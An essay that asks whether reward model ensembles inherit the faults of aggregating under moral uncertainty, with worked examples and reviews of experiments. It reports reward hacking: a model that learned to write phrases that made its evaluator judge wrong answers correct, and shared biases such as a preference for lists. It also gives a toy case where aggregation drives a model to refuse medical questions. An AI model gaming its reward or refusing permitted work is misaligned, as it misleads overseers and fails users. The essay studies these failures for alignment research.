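# Do reward model ensembles inherit the problems of aggregating under moral uncertainty?

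## Reward models, moral theories and how their scores are combined

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgments to assign a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train language models to raise that score on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as explaining a diagnosis or declining a request politely. Some developers use several reward models together, as an ensemble, because any one model makes mistakes, because the people who supply the judgments disagree, or because the developers want the language model to have several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and safety.

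Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is right. A person can know every relevant fact about a choice and still be unsure what to do, because the theories score the options differently. Philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty and have found recurring faults in them.

Combining reward models and combining moral theories are problems of the same form. In both, several members (reward models, groups of raters or moral theories) score the options, each member has a weight, and somebody has to turn the scores into one choice. Both fields usually start with a weighted average. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that ensembles have the faults philosophers have found in combining moral theories, but they may not, because a reward model's scores come from a different source than a moral theory's.

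### How a reward model gets its numbers

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer, and the label records that preference but not its strength.

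The Bradley-Terry model turns such verdicts into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

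To build the reward model, developers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, remove its last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to minimize a loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* as

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

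The sum runs over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the preferred response two points higher, 0.69 if it scores both equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response two points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest corrections where the network is confidently wrong. When annotators disagree about a pair, their comparisons push the scores in opposite directions, and the scores settle at a compromise. In the ideal case, the resulting scores rank responses by Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a response to another drawn at random.

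Only differences enter these formulas. If a developer added 100 to every score for a prompt, neither the loss nor any predicted preference would change, so the comparisons cannot fix a zero point. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, contains a good illustration. Its developers ran one publicly available reward model over three public datasets of human preferences:

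| Dataset | Average score, preferred responses | Average score, rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

In each row, preferred responses score four to seven points higher than rejected ones, but the score levels differ by more than twenty points across rows. Rejected responses in the first dataset outscore preferred responses in the other two. The developers warn against drawing conclusions from this, because the scores have no common zero point across datasets.

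### Training a language model on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a language model to raise a learned reward while staying close to its starting point. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the policy, that is, the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and π_base is the policy at the start. The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they come apart. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. (Many papers write β for the coefficient of the penalty itself, which is the reciprocal.)

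Without the penalty, the language model tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learned score and the true quality rise together at first, but then the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

If nothing limits which policies the training can reach, the objective has an exact solution:

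π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with β times its reward. If the base model produces two responses equally often and one scores half a point higher, that one gets 62% of their combined probability when β is 1 and 99% when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an error in combining judgments that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

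The solution also shows why a single reward model doesn't need a fixed zero. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels. The unit also matters little, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, which developers have to choose anyway. In an ensemble, however, the zero and unit of each member's scores may matter.

Learned rewards are still used, now alongside automatic checks. In *Rufus-Air*, most of the reinforcement learning before the last stage rewards the model for correct answers and for code that passes tests. The last stage uses a reward model, and placing it there gives the language model less time to learn to game it. That stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, but the developers call the reward model's scores unbounded and noisy. Noise is the usual reason for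 building an ensemble, but when scores are unbounded, there is no fixed limit on how extreme one member's score can be.

### Seeds, groups and objectives

Ensembles come in three main kinds, which differ in why the members disagree.

A seed ensemble consists of reward models trained on the same data. Coste and colleagues trained five with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Such models differ only by chance, and the hope is that if one scores a response too highly, the others will not. The experiment compared several ways of combining the five scores. The mean rule averages them. The worst-case rule uses the lowest. The uncertainty-penalized rule subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean, so that disagreement lowers a response's combined score.

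In these tests, a much larger reward model replaced human judges, and the experimenters deliberately mislabelled a quarter of its verdicts to imitate human inconsistency. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, overoptimization still appeared with the mean score but not with the worst-case or penalized score. The results are from 2023 and from small models, but the three rules are still standard. All three are limited by errors that every ensemble member shares. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that averaging does not remove such an error and that the members' scores alone cannot reveal it.

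In a group ensemble, each reward model represents a different group of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses film reviews to show what can happen when a single reward model represents everyone. Most raters wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on the single reward model learned to write very positive reviews and ignored length. The reward model had averaged the groups' preferences, weighting each group by its share of the population. The paper instead fits one reward model per group, using an algorithm that sorts raters by their choices, and trains the language model for whichever group is worst off.

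A small group supplies few comparisons, so a separate reward model trained on them is a poor estimate of what the group wants. The groups that most need their own ensemble member therefore have the least reliable ones. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment for *SharedRep-RLHF*, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came near the majority's.

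The members of an objective ensemble measure different qualities, typically helpfulness and safety. Their disagreement is intended, because a model that optimizes only one quality goes wrong in a predictable way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses a safety classifier as a reward but notes that optimizing for safety alone risks producing a model that simply refuses, so it adds a separate reward model for helpfulness. Safe RLHF puts a limit on one score instead of adding the two. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one model learns helpfulness and another learns harmfulness as a cost, and training maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit.

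More often, developers add the scores together, which requires choosing weights. *PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, includes one target that weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally and others that weight them 0.75 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.75. Another target combines three general-purpose reward models with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, after rescaling each model's scores to the same mean and spread.

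Weights mean different things in different ensembles. Members of a seed ensemble usually get equal weights because nothing distinguishes them in advance. When members represent groups of people, each weight can be the group's share of the population. Weights on objectives reflect the developer's priorities, and it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct.

### Credence and choiceworthiness

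MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) open *Moral Uncertainty* with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she could not find out by learning more about malaria.

Two quantities describe the situation of a morally uncertain person. Her credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the theory's reasons for choosing it. Some theories only rank the options. Others also support claims about how much better one option is than another, for instance that it is slightly better than a second and far better than a third. For those theories, choiceworthiness can be a number.

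MacAskill and colleagues use two cases to argue that Alice should consider how wrong an option is on each theory, rather than simply follow the theory she finds most credible. In the first, she has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. If she follows the more credible theory, she chooses A and accepts a 49% chance of doing something gravely wrong to avoid a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong. In the second case, two theories have equal credence. Two of the options are each permissible on one theory and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option seems the sensible choice, although it is not the best option on either theory. Rules that count only which theories favour an option, or the credence in those theories,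 cannot select it.

Their own default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). It tells Alice to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choiceworthiness of the option on theory i)

The argument for it is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people who are unsure of the facts should weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The theory applies in the same way whether they are uncertain about biology or mathematics, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat morality differently.

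They apply MEC only where theories have unit comparability, which means that a difference of one point amounts to the same thing on every theory. Level comparability is a separate property, which holds if it makes sense to ask whether an option's choiceworthiness on one theory is higher than some option's choiceworthiness on another. Ranking options by weighted average requires only unit comparability. They use other rules when theories lack even that.

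Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied the idea to machine learning in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained simple agents on trolley problems, dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and wrote MEC as a reward function, which is the sum of each theory's choiceworthiness times the credence in it. If the theories are replaced with reward models, the formula is the weighted mean of an ensemble.

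| Moral uncertainty | Reward model ensemble |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Member |
| Credence in the theory | Weight of the member |
| Option | Response to a prompt |
| Choiceworthiness | Score |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Maximizing the weighted mean |

The match is close but imperfect. Alice picks one option, whereas RLHF shifts probabilities, so the response with the highest mean score becomes more likely by the largest factor relative to the base model, but the trained model may still give other responses. Credence is also a degree of belief that a theory is true. It therefore suits a seed ensemble, where each model could be right or wrong about the quality being scored, better than it suits a group of raters, whose preferences are not hypotheses.

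### A medical question and three members

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a medical question, say about the highest safe dose of a painkiller. There are three candidate responses. A is a full answer, B is an answer with warnings, and C is a refusal. An ensemble has three members, U, V and W, with these weights and scores:

| Member | Weight | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) |
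|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| V | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| W | 0.1 | −60 | −20 | 0 |
| Weighted mean | | −4.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

For A, the full answer, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−60) = −4.8. For B, the answer with warnings, it is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.1. For C, the refusal, it is −0.6 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.9, which is the highest of the three. If the base model produces the three responses equally often, then after RLHF with β = 1 the model refuses 54% of the time, answers with warnings 45% of the time, and answers in full 1% of the time. With β = 10, the model refuses 88% of the time.

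U and V, which hold nine tenths of the weight, both put the refusal last. Is it acceptable that it wins?

If W is right that a full answer does enormous harm, then a one-in-ten chance of that harm is a good reason to hold back, and ignoring it would be as reckless as Alice following her 51% theory. This argument depends on whether W's scores measure harm. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, W's 20-point lead for C over B means that raters would prefer the refusal in all but about two of a billion comparisons. No set of human labels could establish odds like that, so such a gap in a real reward model would come largely from extrapolation.

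Several different faults could therefore produce the same table. One is that the members' scores share no unit or zero, so a point from W is not equivalent to a point from U. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of one theory that counts in "utils" and another that counts in "micro-utils", whose numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes. Reward models trained independently can also differ in both scale and offset, so Afrin and Shihab convert every judge's scores to a common scale before averaging them.

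An aggregation rule is fanatical if it lets a reward model or moral theory with arbitrarily low weight decide the outcome when its scores are extreme enough. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, but a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong is enough for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to forbid the lie. Putting the theories on a common scale would not help, because the problem comes from the size of the stakes, not the units.

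Swamping occurs when a member's scores vary more than the others', prompt after prompt, so that it regularly decides more than its weight warrants. This can happen without extreme scores. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn written music into computer programs, warns that the high-variance components in a weighted sum of rewards can dominate even when their weights imply they should not.

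The natural remedy is normalization, which rescales every member's scores to a standard spread before they are added. *GDPO* (2026) does this separately for each reward within each group of responses to the same prompt. But rescaling introduces distortions of its own, above all the loss of information about how much is at stake. These side effects can appear even with a single reward. In one stage of *Rufus-Air*, the model made 16 attempts at each question. The developers calculated that dividing by the spread of the scores would give a lone success +3.75 whether it beat the other attempts by a full point or by a tenth of a point. They left the division out, and the model did better on held-out questions.

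## Disagreement from error and disagreement in values

The suspicion that ensembles share the faults of moral aggregation rests on a short argument:

1. A fault such as fanaticism follows from the form of an aggregation rule, whatever the scores stand for.
2. Reward model ensembles use rules of the same form.
3. Therefore, reward model ensembles have the same fault.

The first premise is largely algebra. In the medical example, the refusal beats the answer with warnings because W's weighted margin in its favor (0.1 × 20) is larger than the weighted margin of U and V against it (0.9 × 2). The arithmetic would be the same if U, V and W were moral theories or measuring instruments.

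The second premise is literally true of the weighted mean, which has the same formula as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes comparing moral theories as "formally analogous" to the older economic problem of comparing different people's utilities. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) connect the two problems more directly by treating the credence in a moral theory as the share of people who endorse it. They then use the combined evaluation as an artificial agent's reward.

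But the algebra shows only that the two rules share a property. Whether that property is a fault depends on what the scores are and why they are being combined. If one broken thermometer reads 5,000 degrees, it can dominate a weighted mean of several thermometers, and the remedy is to discard it. A morally uncertain person can't discard a theory merely because lying is a far more serious wrong under that theory than under the others.

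There are three main reasons to doubt that reward model ensembles inherit the faults. The members of a seed ensemble all estimate the same thing, nobody can be unfair to a theory, and trained scores may never be as extreme as those in philosophers' examples.

### Estimates, bets and compromises

If one model in a seed ensemble scores a response half a point too high and another scores it half a point too low, the mean of their two scores is correct.

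Moral theories do not surround the truth in this way. If one theory forbids Doug's life-saving lie and another requires it, at most one of them is right, and the truth is not a midpoint on which the lie is half wrong. Somebody who maximizes expected choiceworthiness is betting, with their credences in the theories as the odds.

Groups of raters can disagree without either group being mistaken, as the majority and minority did in the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues. The mean of their scores is a compromise between people, and it can be a bad one even if each reward model describes its group perfectly.

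Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, offer a vocabulary for these differences. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of one option, such as privacy and truthfulness, into an overall value. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the possible facts and moral views, each weighted by its probability, and its formula includes maximizing expected choiceworthiness as a special case. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people into a collective choice. Reward model ensembles fall under all three:

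| Members | What their scores are | What the mean is | Type of aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Estimates of one quality | A better estimate | Uncertainty |
| Moral theories | Rival views, at most one of them right | A bet | Uncertainty |
| Groups of raters | What different people want | A compromise | Social |
| Objectives | Different qualities of a response | A trade-off | Value |

Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation only moves the moral choices to the design of the procedure. Somebody still has to decide who has a say, how to measure what they think, and which rule combines the results. Developers often turn to aggregation hoping to avoid moral theory, since a machine could do what people collectively want even if they can't agree on what is right.

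Their running example shows how the same inputs can lead to different verdicts under different rules. A content moderation system has to decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. In a toy version, leaving the photograph up has two considerations in its favour, historical importance and public access, and one against it, the child's dignity. Censoring it has one in favour and one against. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the system may only leave the photograph up. If a single unfavourable consideration is enough to rule an option out, neither option is permissible.

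RLHF also involves a choice of voting rule, though developers may not think of it that way. If a developer pools everybody's comparisons and trains a single reward model, then in the ideal case its scores rank responses by Borda count, which is one voting rule among many.

### Fairness and extreme scores

Complaints about the treatment of moral theories are often framed in terms of fairness. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a principle of equity among moral theories, which assigns the same degree of rightness to every theory's best option in a situation, and the same lower degree to every theory's worst. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

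The objection is strong because a moral theory has no interests. When one person weighs several theories, a rule that gives utilitarianism little influence in cases where it implies little is at stake does not wrong anyone by treating the theory unfairly. Raters do have interests, so if one group loses on nearly every prompt because its reward model happens to produce a narrow range of scores, its members have a legitimate complaint. They may have one even if they care less about the outcome than other raters do, since elections count a mild preference as a full vote.

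So this difference does not always favour ensembles. Complaints of unfairness don't apply to a seed ensemble, because a random seed has no claim to influence. They may apply to a group ensemble, even where they would make little sense for moral theories. A group ensemble also raises the question of whether to aggregate at all. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be left to the individual. If a phone's owner objects to nudity and wants it blocked on the phone, a vote among all users would override the owner's autonomy.

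The doubt about extreme scores is more convincing. In Doug's case, one theory counts lying as infinitely wrong, but a neural network outputs only finite numbers. Bradley-Terry training also pushes two scores apart more weakly as the preferred response's lead grows. At a lead of 10 points, the push is about 11,000 times weaker than when the scores are tied.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the error in a learned reward can grow without limit, even when training has minimized the loss perfectly, because comparisons do not record the strength of a preference. Some of this error is harmless in a single model, such as a constant added to all scores for a prompt, but the rest is not. They also derive that the damage to the trained model depends on the exponential of the ratio of the error to the strength of the KL penalty,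 so a few large errors can do more harm than many small ones.

Optimization also tends to exploit these errors. A reward model may give moderate scores to every response in its test set and still give an extreme score to some other response, and training on the reward pushes a language model toward that response. How extreme the scores become is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a test set and a training run.

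### Experiments with seed ensembles

If seed ensembles have a single target, there should be evidence that combining their members brings the result closer to it. Coste and colleagues provided some in 2023. Of the three rules they compared, only the uncertainty-penalized rule has a setting to choose. For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k and mean m, it gives a response the score

m − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

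The coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized, and 0.5 worked best for picking the best of many responses. With correct training labels, each of the three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, as measured by the large model that stood in for human judges. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%.

They also trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. The worst-case and penalized rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the quality of the result. This may be because a language model trained on the mean can raise its score with a response that only one member overrates, while the other two rules make this harder. With mislabelled data, the variance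 among the members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained on a penalized score.

These results support the view that a seed ensemble corrects error, but all disagreement in the experiment was error by design. Human annotators typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of comparisons. The experiment imitated this by mislabelling some of a single judge's verdicts, so every response had one correct score and any departure from it was a mistake. This is a reasonable model of tired or careless raters, but a poor model of raters who want different kinds of film review. The results are therefore little evidence of how the three rules would serve raters whose preferences differ.

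Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

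The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant dialogues, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when the experimenters used two models with different pretraining seeds to select the best of 16 responses, the models selected different ones more than half the time. Agreement fell further during RLHF, as the language model moved towards responses that its own reward model scored highly.

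The experimenters built ensembles of five, after adding a small term to the loss to pin down the free constant in each model's scores. For the largest models, they measured how often the selected Reddit summary beat one from the language model before optimization:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
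| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Members with different pretraining seeds made more varied errors, so the ensemble could correct more of them. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule did worse than the alternatives overall, although it had done well for Coste and colleagues.

Fu and Xue (2026) found a similar pattern in *UMM-RM* when they compared the three rules on ensembles of four small reward models. On a test of helpfulness comparisons, the mean scored 55.0%, the worst-case rule 54.8% and the penalized rule 54.6%. This near-tie is more informative than the improvement over a single reward model, which scored 44.6%. That is worse than guessing, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to better models.

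Even very similar reward models can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models trained on the same preferences, with only about 2,000 adjustable parameters each. The models still disagreed about the same responses in tests of chat, safety and reasoning, and the paper concludes that the differences were more than superficial noise.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

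Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a mathematical argument for averaging. Let r* be the true reward, and suppose r₁ to r_n are bounded reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, for instance from repeated training runs. Suppose also that they are right on average, meaning that for every prompt and response the expected value of rᵢ equals r*. Then, as n grows, the true reward of a language model trained on the mean of the n models approaches what it would have reached by training on r* itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

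The proof has two steps. The first shows that the true reward lost by training on an imperfect score is at most

C · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square error of the score)

where both quantities are measured on responses from the base model, and C depends on the strength of the KL penalty. The second step is the familiar statistics of averages. When errors are independent and centred on zero, the root-mean-square error of their mean falls as 1/√n. Going from 5 members to 20 therefore halves this bound.

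The theorem describes the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which practical training may not reach. In the same paper's experiments, picking the best of N responses came close to the theoretical limit. PPO fell well short, as did group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to each prompt and rewards each one by its standing in the group.

The assumptions are a bigger limitation. Suppose every member overrates answers formatted as lists by half a point. The mean of a thousand such members also overrates them by half a point, which is enough to change the trained model's behaviour drastically if the KL penalty is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

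Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once in a seed ensemble. If one treats the training data as fixed, different seeds produce independent models, but any misleading pattern in the data pushes them all the same way, so they are not right on average. If one instead treats the data as a random draw that might be right on average, the models are no longer independent, because they all use the same draw.

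Eisenstein and colleagues found five shared errors of this kind. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, roughly half were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. The members agreed in scoring these changes as improvements, so no rule that looks for disagreement could have caught them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles give useful warnings about borderline cases but can be confidently wrong far from their training data, where all members extrapolate in the same direction.

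Using members from different model families may not solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested the idea on school mathematics, where every question has one right answer and values play no part. They trained a small language model without showing it any solutions. An evaluator, at first the same model, received each attempt and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which raised the evaluator's probability of "Yes".

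They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging logarithms is fairly strict, because a single evaluator that puts the probability of a mistake near 1 lowers the reward a lot. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed because the model had found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

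Adding outside information worked better than adding evaluators. When the experimenters put the correct answer into 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share.

The objection about a common target is therefore partly right for seed ensembles. Their members share a target, so their disagreement is not a moral conflict and concerns about fairness don't apply. But sharing a target does not make their errors independent, and the worst failures in these experiments occurred where the members agreed. The same problem arises under moral uncertainty when every theory someone takes seriously is wrong about the same thing, and no rule for weighing those theories can help there either.

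### Penalizing disagreement between people

A rule that is sensible for error can be wrong for values. Suppose three members with equal weight score two responses, x and y:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1.1, 1.1, 10 | 4.07 | 17.60 | −4.73 |

Every member prefers y, but the uncertainty-penalized rule chooses x. This violates unanimity, also called the Pareto condition, under which the combination should prefer one response to another if every member does. The mean and the worst-case rule both satisfy it. Here the mean favours y by 4.07 to 1, and the worst-case rule by 1.1 to 1.

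The violation occurs because a higher score from one member can lower the combined score. With λ = 0.5, this happens when a member's score is more than one point above the mean. Suppose the third member's score for y starts at 1.1 and rises. The combined score rises to 1.35 when the third score reaches 2.6, and then falls. Once the third score passes about 4.4, the combined score for y is low enough that x wins.

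The result also depends on the unit. If all six scores are divided by ten, y wins by 0.32 to 0.10, because the variance shrinks a hundredfold while the mean shrinks only tenfold. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead removes this dependence, but the rule can still violate unanimity. Eisenstein and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, which would give y −0.13 on the original scores, still below x. For n members with equal weight, such a rule is certain to respect unanimity only if the multiple is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three members and 0.5 for five.

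If the three members differ only in their random seed, choosing x can be reasonable. A score of 10 from one model and 1.1 from the two others suggests that y is unlike anything in the training data. The two lower scores may then be unreliable as well, and a cautious developer might prefer the response that the models can score reliably. All three models score y above x, but this is only evidence that y is better, and the wide spread in their scores for y is a reason to distrust it.

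This defence fails if the members are groups of people. Two groups would be slightly better off with y, and the third would be much better off. Choosing x leaves all three worse off by their own standards, and the reason for choosing x is that one group would gain so much from y.

Some designs risk treating disagreement in values as error. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), several annotators rate each action, and the method treats their ratings as noisy samples of one reward. It adjusts an action's score for disagreement among the annotators as well as for disagreement within an ensemble of learned value estimates. This makes sense if the annotators differ because the task is ambiguous or their attention slips. If they differ in what they value, the method treats a minority's strong preference as measurement error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework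 for reward models that output an estimate of their own uncertainty, separates the two kinds of disagreement more carefully. Its confidence bounds cover only the uncertainty from limited training data, and it treats uncertainty in the preferences themselves separately.

Philosophers regard failures of this kind as serious. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues against simply following the theory one finds most credible, because this can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory one has any credence in. Baum and Slavkovik include unanimity among the conditions for social aggregation and call it particularly defensible.

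Szabo and Modgil give a possible exception. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness can violate unanimity if the credences differ from option to option. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need later. The robot has little time to calculate, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable, and Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of utilitarianism for that option alone.

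When a theory's weight differs between options, the weighted means can reverse a preference that all the theories share. For example, one theory scores option a at 10 and option b at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both prefer a. If the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b, and the second has 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, the weighted means are 2.8 for a and 8.2 for b, so b ranks higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that overriding the shared preference is not necessarily undesirable.

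The same thing can happen in an ensemble that weights each reward model by its reliability on the response in question. It may be acceptable there, because the weights represent how likely each score is to be accurate. It is much harder to justify when the weights are shares of the population, because a group's size doesn't depend on the response.

Developers therefore need to know which kind of disagreement they have, and they may not be able to tell from ordinary preference data. Suppose 70% of labels favour one response and 30% the other. Every rater might prefer the first but mark the wrong one 30% of the time, or 30% of raters might consistently prefer the second. The Bradley-Terry model fits both cases with the same lead of 0.85 points. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases. If the slips are independent, raters in the first case would repeat their verdict only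 58% of the time, while raters in the second case always would.

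## Comparing the scores of different members

Taking a weighted mean of the ensemble members' scores assumes that a point is worth the same from each member. Knowing why the members disagree does not justify this assumption. A similar assumption is hard to justify for moral theories, which philosophers call the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. The problem arises even for two theories as similar as total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person.

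MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness is now 1, it falls by 0.5, while total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion. If a point of average happiness counts the same as a point of total happiness, the gain according to total utilitarianism is 12 billion times the loss according to average utilitarianism. Anybody who maximizes expected choiceworthiness must then support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% sure of average utilitarianism, a result Hedden considers crazy.

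A different exchange rate helps only in some cases. Suppose a point of average happiness counts for 6 billion points of total happiness, so that both theories put the same value on making everyone alive today slightly happier. The policy then wins if one's credence in total utilitarianism is above a third, which seems reasonable. But if the population rose to a trillion for the same fall in the average, a credence of 0.6% would be enough. Hedden concludes that no exchange rate works, because for a given fall in average happiness, average utilitarianism dominates when the population increase is small and total utilitarianism when it is large.

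### Do moral theories have a common scale?

MacAskill and colleagues list Hudson, Gracely, and Gustafsson and Torpman among the sceptics who think such comparisons are impossible, and John Broome among those who think they almost always fail.

The most general sceptical argument is that if a moral theory is nothing more than its ranking of options, no fact makes a point of choiceworthiness on one theory larger or smaller than a point on another. Suppose a theory ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. Saying that A beats B by as much as B beats C then means that B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Such a ranking fixes the ratios between differences within the theory but not the unit, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 300, 200, 100 represent the same ranking.

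A sceptic about such comparisons can still follow the single most credible theory, since that requires none. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that if every small variation counts as a separate theory, a person may have to base every choice on a theory in which they have less than 1% credence. Gustafsson himself has since given up the rule.

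MacAskill and colleagues answer that the argument about units would rule out comparisons that seem obvious. One version of utilitarianism counts only human welfare and another also counts animal welfare, but they agree about humans, so saving a human life appears to be worth the same on both. People also compare moral views when they say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could reply that this means only that the act ranks lower on Jane's list than on James's. But ranks alone could not explain why it seems reasonable to accept a slight wrong to avoid a fairly probable grave one.

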